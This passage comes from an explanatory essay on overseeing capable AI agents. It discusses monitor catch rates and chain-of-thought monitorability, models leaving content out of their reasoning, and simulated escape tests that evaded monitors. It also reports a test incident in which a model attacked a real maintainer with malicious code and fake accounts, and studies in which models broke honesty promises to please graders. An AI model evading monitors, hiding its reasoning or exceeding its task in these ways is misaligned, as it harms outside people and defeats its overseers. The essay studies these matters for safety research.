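Models with longer time horizons were better at monitoring and at avoiding detection, so stronger agents do not make oversight harder if monitors keep pace. Better information can also make up for some of the capability gap. Access to GPT-5's reasoning raised monitors' catch rates by more than 50 percentage points. The effect was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because monitors saw only summaries of its reasoning, or because they already caught it very often without the summaries.

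*Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, likewise finds that a weak monitor does better against a strong agent when it can read the agent's reasoning and has more computing time. A developer can therefore give a trusted weak monitor more computing time instead of using a stronger one it trusts less. The study scores a monitor by multiplying the share of misconduct it catches by the share of good conduct it passes. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and passes 90 per cent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

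A weak model can also supervise a stronger one by labelling its training examples. In 2023, Burns and colleagues found that the stronger model sometimes becomes more accurate than the labels it learned from, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. Suppose the weak model mislabels 20 per cent of examples at random. The strong model cannot predict which labels are wrong, so it may learn the rule behind the correct ones. But if the weak model always labels confident answers as correct, the strong model can learn that mistake as easily as the rule.

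A strong model can also be more accurate than its teacher and still be unsafe. It may be able to produce the right answer but give a different one when that earns more reward, and better generalization does not solve this incentive problem.

### Reasoning that a monitor can read

Reading an agent's reasoning helps a weak monitor only if the agent has to write down its important steps and cannot easily leave out the revealing ones. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. Later tests suggest that both conditions are weakening.

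UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on pre-release model tests and reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved only problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test did not measure how often models leave content out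 without being told to.

In another test, the institute told models to escape a simulated isolated environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alert in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused in 64 per cent of runs, so about 16 per cent of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. A newer model, code-named DERWENT, succeeded in 32 per cent of its attempts. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex actions.

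These results show how monitoring changed from one generation of models to the next, but they don't measure how much it weakens for each point of capability gap. They suggest that a monitor may lose information as agents improve, even if its own abilities stay the same. The estimates by Engels and colleagues do not separate this loss from the overseer's lack of skill.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, finds that models that predict text better after their initial training are also better at solving problems without written reasoning. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. Wang and colleagues call these abilities imperfect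 proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers make them more capable.

Since better text prediction is a main goal of initial training, developers can't easily avoid this side effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks all leading developers to publish how the two are related in their models, as OpenAI has done. Outsiders could then estimate how much unwritten reasoning to expect from a new model.

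Further training may restore some of the lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so it does not directly teach the model to evade one. It made reasoning easier to monitor in three models where it had become harder to monitor, in one case because the model had been trained against a monitor. In models without this loss, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses. It is not yet known whether the method can keep pace as models get better at reasoning without writing it down.

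### Calibrated caution

An overseer who cannot judge every action might still limit how often harmful ones occur. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes a method that becomes more cautious after each harmful action and less cautious after each safe one. At every step, the agent proposes several actions and scores each for usefulness. One option is always a safe fallback, such as doing nothing.

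Several weaker overseers then score every option. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and the fallback's, so the overseers do not have to agree on what the agent should do. The method picks the action with the highest value of

usefulness − *λ* × penalty,

where *λ* is the current level of caution. Suppose a bold action has usefulness 0.9 and penalty 2, while the fallback has usefulness 0.3 and penalty 0. If *λ* is 0.2, the bold action scores 0.5 and goes ahead. If *λ* is 0.4, it scores 0.1 and the fallback wins.

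After each action, someone reports a loss of 1 if it was harmful and 0 if it was not. The method then changes *λ* by *η* × (loss − *α*), where *α* is the target rate of harm and *η* sets the size of the change. With *η* = 0.3 and *α* = 0.05, each harmful action raises *λ* by 0.285 and each safe one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 safe actions to offset the increase in *λ* from one harmful action, so *λ* has no net change when one action in 20 is harmful.

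The guarantee follows from the same balance. Let *L* be a level of caution at which the method always picks the fallback. Harm then stops and *λ* falls, so *λ* can never rise above *L* + *η*. If it starts at *λ*₀, then after *N* actions

average harm ≤ *α* + ((*L* − *λ*₀)/*η* + 1)/*N*.

With *L* = 3, *λ*₀ = 0 and the earlier values, the limit is about 8.7 per cent after 300 actions and 6.1 per cent after 1,000. The limit is invariant across the AI's strategies because it holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chooses.

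The capability gap affects the result through *L*. Suppose harmful actions become ten times harder for the overseers to distinguish from the fallback, so the overseers penalise them a tenth as much. The level of caution needed to stop harm can then rise from 3 to 30. After 300 actions, the limit would be about 39 per cent, and getting as close to the target as before would take roughly ten times as many actions. If the overseers score a harmful action exactly the same as the fallback, no level of caution will stop it and the guarantee fails.

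The method also depends on accurate reports of harm. Random errors average out over time, and a fixed reporting delay loosens the limit only temporarily. But if reviewers consistently miss half of all harmful actions, a 5 per cent target could allow a true rate of about 10 per cent. A wide capability gap makes such misses more likely, although harm is sometimes easier to recognise after it has happened.

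Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a minimal patch, a moderate one and a thorough one. In about half the cases, it was told to plant a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch, and the minimal patch served as the fallback.

| Rule for choosing a patch | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Issues solved |
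|---|---|---|
| Always minimal | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but the overseers' judgment may have contributed little. Much of the method's safety seems to have come from choosing less useful patches rather than from recognising flawed ones. A rule that picked the thorough patch at random 9 per cent of the time, and the minimal one otherwise, would also produce flaws in about 5 per cent of cases and would solve about 13.5 per cent of issues. The method solved only two or three more of the 300 issues than this rule would.

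The method has a clearer advantage in adapting to change. When the share of thorough patches with flaws jumped from 20 to 80 per cent partway through a run, the method kept the rate within about 2 percentage points of its target. A majority vote with an adjustable threshold let the rate rise well above the target.

In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure game in which some choices were unethical, while five copies of Haiku 4.5 oversaw it. With a 15 per cent target, violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent, and the agent earned about as much reward as without oversight.

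Neither test required the weaker overseers to report the harm. The researchers knew which patches had planted flaws, and separate copies of Sonnet 4.5, the same model as the agent, identified violations in the game. An overseer who had only weaker models would need another source for these reports.

Overman and Bayati warn that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. With the values in the worked example, the guarantee allows about 11 harmful actions beyond the target rate while *λ* adjusts, however low the target is. Starting with *λ* at *L* reduces this allowance to one, but even one may be too many if the harm is irreversible.

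## Do trained AI systems behave like the players in these models?

The guarantee for calibrated caution holds whatever the agent is trying to achieve, but most models of oversight require stronger assumptions about the agent. A deterrence threshold, for example, is useful only if the agent's payoffs are fairly stable and its behaviour changes when its incentives do. Researchers have begun to test both assumptions on language models.

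### Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

In training, a grader (usually another program) scores a model's answers. A model that pursues high scores and one that pursues what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguish the two by changing the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

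The method trains two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents swap the two styles. If the two copies write different code, the difference shows whether the model follows the grader or the users. Documents about the grader alone would not show this, because a model could treat the grader's rewards as evidence of what users want.

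To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They then applied it to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. During that run, the model increasingly sided with the grader in 14 coding tests. Its preferences among the other parties changed little.

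A further test had the model promise to be honest, then gave it a task it could complete only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other set swapped their preferences.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
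| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the earlier snapshot's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late snapshot's odds by about 68. The late snapshot therefore responded to incentives much as the deterrence models assume. But it also followed the grader against the stated wishes of the company's leadership, so any mistake in the grader would carry over into the model's behavior.

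Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests had a similar effect, increasing its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results concern particular tasks and unreleased snapshots. Both sets of documents also made the earlier snapshot break far fewer promises, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that simply reading about honesty made the model more honest. The finding may not extend to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one course project on a different model, so it does not overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking.

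### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that if total computing power stays the same, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts. If they all use one task, the AI system can practice a trick that works only on that task up to 10,000 times. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 tasks, the system can practice each such trick at most 100 times. A strategy of working out what the grader rewards can still benefit from all 10,000 attempts, as long as practice on one task helps with the others.

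An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, explores this idea in a simple model. In its simulations, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still take over if training was varied enough. This result depends on the assumptions that reasoning about reward earns more reward on average than task-specific habits and carries over to new tasks at least as well. *Physics of RL* calls some of its assumptions unrealistic. One commenter points out that arithmetic carries over well without being a form of reward-seeking, so varied training could favour useful general skills too.

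If the prediction is right, the varied training that developers use to make models more capable may also make a model respond more consistently to whatever it believes is being scored. Audits and penalties would then work better when the model expects to be scored, but protect less when it doesn't.

### The same game in different words

In game theory, two situations with the same players, moves, information and payoffs are the same game, even if they are described with different stories. Language models have not always treated them that way. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 four two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in several settings, such as diplomacy or sharing between friends. GPT-3.5's choices depended heavily on the setting. GPT-4's choices depended more on the payoffs, but it made only coarse distinctions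 between games.

A player whose choices change with the setting may still be consistent. For example, someone who cares about their friends has a reason to cooperate with them that the game's points don't include. However, Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024) found in *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* that models' choices could depend on where an option appeared in the prompt. No payoff that depends only on outcomes can explain a choice that changes with the order of the options.

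Both studies used models that are now old, so they provide little evidence of how often current systems make such errors. They do show why a test with a single wording is weak evidence of a model's payoffs. A developer could repeat a game with new stories, labels and orderings, and treat only behaviour that persists in every version as a response to incentives.

### Statements about harm and actual conduct

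A second incident in July 2026, separate from the attack on Hugging Face, provides evidence from more recent models. During a cybersecurity test by UK AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who was not involved in the test. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

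In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation.

With about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16. An explicit instruction not to attack had a much larger effect, although the model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

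Other models showed the same pattern as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed clear evidence of a gap.

Evidence of harm should have changed a model's conduct if avoiding harm to people had a large weight in its payoff and it acted on the beliefs it stated. Avoiding harm may have had little weight compared with completing the task, or the model may have formed different beliefs while working. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the maintainer was simulated, but its evidence did not support this. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such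 files too.

In all the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found, the model argued that the maintainer was simulated, the conclusion that would let it carry on. They call this a form of motivated reasoning and think a drive to complete the task probably caused it, but their evidence for the cause is indirect because they lacked details of the model's training. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may also accept these arguments.

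They then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical barriers |
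| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but their reasons suggest different risks. A model that stops mainly because an attack looks difficult may go ahead when one looks easy. In this respect, it resembles the players in the inspection game more than a model that treats the attack as forbidden does.

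The low scores of the newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret. These models suspected that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Their scores may reflect better values, better recognition of tests, or both. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate might differ in a real environment.

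### Payoffs that depend on the situation

The incident is hard to reconcile with a player that has one fixed set of payoffs and describes them truthfully when asked. It fits better with Agarwal and colleagues' operational definition of incentives, in which a payoff summarises what training reinforces. Training may reinforce persistence in long tasks and careful answers to questions about harm, in which case the same model has different effective payoffs in the two situations. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input.

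An overseer who measures a payoff in one situation and applies it to another can set the wrong audit rate. In the inspection game, tripling the solver's gain from misconduct would raise the deterrence threshold from 20 to 60 per cent. If the gain is that large only in long tasks, an audit rate of 25 per cent would deter misconduct in other tasks but not in long ones.

Training can also change payoffs in ways that are hard to predict. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that noticeable features of the environments drove what the agents pursued in new ones. Arike, Donoway and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* that an agent's goals may also shift gradually during a long run without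 human oversight.

Even a reliable measure of reward-seeking would leave some uncertainty about a model's motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks. For example, a model that aims only for a high current score may ignore a threat of retraining, while one that aims to keep its present behaviour may do a great deal to avoid retraining.

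Defenders of the game models can reply that an overseer does not need exact payoffs. It can base the audit rate on the largest gain it considers plausible and measure again after each stage of training, though this means more audits. It can also rely on guarantees that hold against any strategy, such as the reviewer's random coverage of medicine and coding, but it still needs an accurate list of what the system can do. Neither approach requires the overseer to trust the system's account of its motives.

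### Copies of one model

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. This condition is hard to apply to copies of one model, because retraining changes them all. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats the copies of an agent as a lineage with one shared policy. Copies may behave differently, but selection acts on the whole lineage.

The distinction can reverse a prediction. In the earlier example of two agents that share a computing service, both send unlimited requests, and each company gets 1 instead of 99.

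Now suppose the agents are copies with a shared policy that limits requests with probability *p*. If only one copy limits its requests, its company gets 0 and the other gets 100, as before, so each company's average payoff is

99*p*² + 100*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 98*p* + 1.

This is highest when both copies always limit their requests. Training therefore favours limiting requests if it selects among whole lineages by their total results, but favours unlimited requests if it rewards each copy for its own result and treats the other's behaviour as fixed.

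Restraint helps here because the companies want their agents to cooperate. But the same shared policy would make it easier for a solver and an auditor built from one model to collude. An analyst can adapt the game by treating all copies of a model as one player with many moves.

### Are people a better fit?

People do not reliably play equilibrium strategies either. In Rauhut and Junker's experiments, the inspection game failed to predict the fall in theft but correctly predicted that inspectors would check less often. A model can therefore help predict the direction of a change even when its exact rates are wrong.

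This comparison is only partly reassuring, however, because the participants' departures from equilibrium made punishment more effective than predicted, and an AI system's departures may not. Mythos 5 kept attacking after the evidence of harm should have stopped it. Training also gives a model far more practice than the 30 rounds those participants had, so a model may come closer than people to a best response in situations that resemble its training but behave less predictably elsewhere.

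A model of incentives that fits today's systems may also fail for more capable ones. In the 100 scenarios, attempted attacks rose from 0 per cent with GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that greater capability may partly explain this, since more capable models face fewer practical barriers. An overseer who had estimated GPT-5.5's payoffs from its behaviour might have concluded that it had no motive to attack when it only lacked the ability.

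More capable models may also recognise the experiments that measure their payoffs, and Højmark and colleagues give examples of this. In one, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice, so its reward-seeking looked like loyalty to users.

### Relying on character

Some argue instead that developers should rely less on incentives and more on a system's character and values. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in 2026, Anthropic generally favours cultivating good values and judgement over imposing strict rules. The main argument for this approach is that audits and penalties work only where someone has foreseen the misconduct and can detect it, whereas a system with good values would also behave well in situations nobody anticipated.

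*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes one way training might do this. It uses "motivation" to mean a high-level feature inside the model that helps produce behaviour, without assuming any felt desire. Training can reinforce only the motivations a model acts on, so a developer may be able to influence which motivations the model ends up with by changing which ones it tries.

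Some evidence suggests that good conduct can generalise. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated an OpenAI experiment that used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. In an open model with about 20 billion parameters, the training improved behaviour in areas it had not covered and made the model harder to corrupt with hostile instructions. Results on other models were much weaker, which Samyani and Jozdien attribute to the quality of their data and to newer models having less room to improve.

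Critics can point out that character is hard to verify. A reward-seeker will display good character if it expects a grader to look for it. The gap between Mythos 5's words and its actions also shows that good answers about harm do not guarantee good conduct in a long task.

Flawed rewards may also weaken the honest motives a model starts with. Suppose a model acts from honest motives in 90 per cent of its attempts and from reward-seeking in 10 per cent. If both earn the same reward, training does not favour either motive. If reward-seeking earns slightly more, so that its odds rise by 10 per cent each round, it will account for half of all attempts after about 23 rounds. A developer who relies on the model's character therefore still has to correct the grader's errors.

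Character can make incentives more effective, though. If training in good values halves a model's gain from misconduct in the inspection game, the audit rate needed to deter misconduct falls from 20 to 10 per cent. The overseer could then keep auditing at the old rate in case it has overestimated the model's character.

### Giving AI systems enforceable claims

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose changing the incentives for both people and AI systems. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) considers advanced AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. If the law treats such a system as property, people can switch it off or retrain it at will, and it has no lawful way to protect its goals. Each side may then gain by acting against the other first. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, which the invented payoffs below illustrate, with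 people's payoffs listed first.

| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People leave AI alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **People attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Salib and Goldstein would change this by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue over wrongs done to them. The two sides could then trade, and a side that attacked would lose the benefits of future trade. If those benefits are worth 3 to each side, mutual peace gives each a payoff of 6, more than the 5 from a surprise attack.

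Peace is then an equilibrium, but so is mutual attack, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Each side prefers peace only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to keep the peace. The legal rights therefore have to be credible before either side relies on them. A court order protects an AI system's property only if the developer cannot evade it, for example by retraining the system to give up its claim.

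A wide capability gap may also defeat the scheme. If a much more capable system could expect 8 from attacking, trade worth 3 would no longer be enough. Trade would still have some value, because even a system that is better at everything can gain by leaving some work to people and using its own time elsewhere. Economists call this comparative advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that trade is worth more than taking what people own. AI systems could also gain a great deal of influence without attacking anyone, by lawfully accumulating property.

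The proposal also assumes that an AI system wants something that money or property can buy later, which may not be true of a model that cares only about its score on the current task. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests a narrower approach for such cases. The developer would give the system what it wants when that takes few resources, and withhold it after noticing dangerous behaviour. This would reduce what the system could gain by disempowering its developers and might make it more willing to reveal its motives.

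The payment then works like the penalty gap in the inspection game. If the payment is worth 5 to the system and the developer notices dangerous behaviour 20 per cent of the time, the threat of losing it deters only actions that gain the system less than 1. The threat does not deter behaviour that the developer cannot detect. The offer may also not be credible to the system, because no court would enforce it.

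Both proposals must also specify who receives the benefit. If a contract belongs to one copy of a model, the other copies may have no reason to honour it. If it belongs to all of them, the rest could lose their claim when one copy misbehaves, and a developer that releases a new version would have to decide whether that version inherits the contract.
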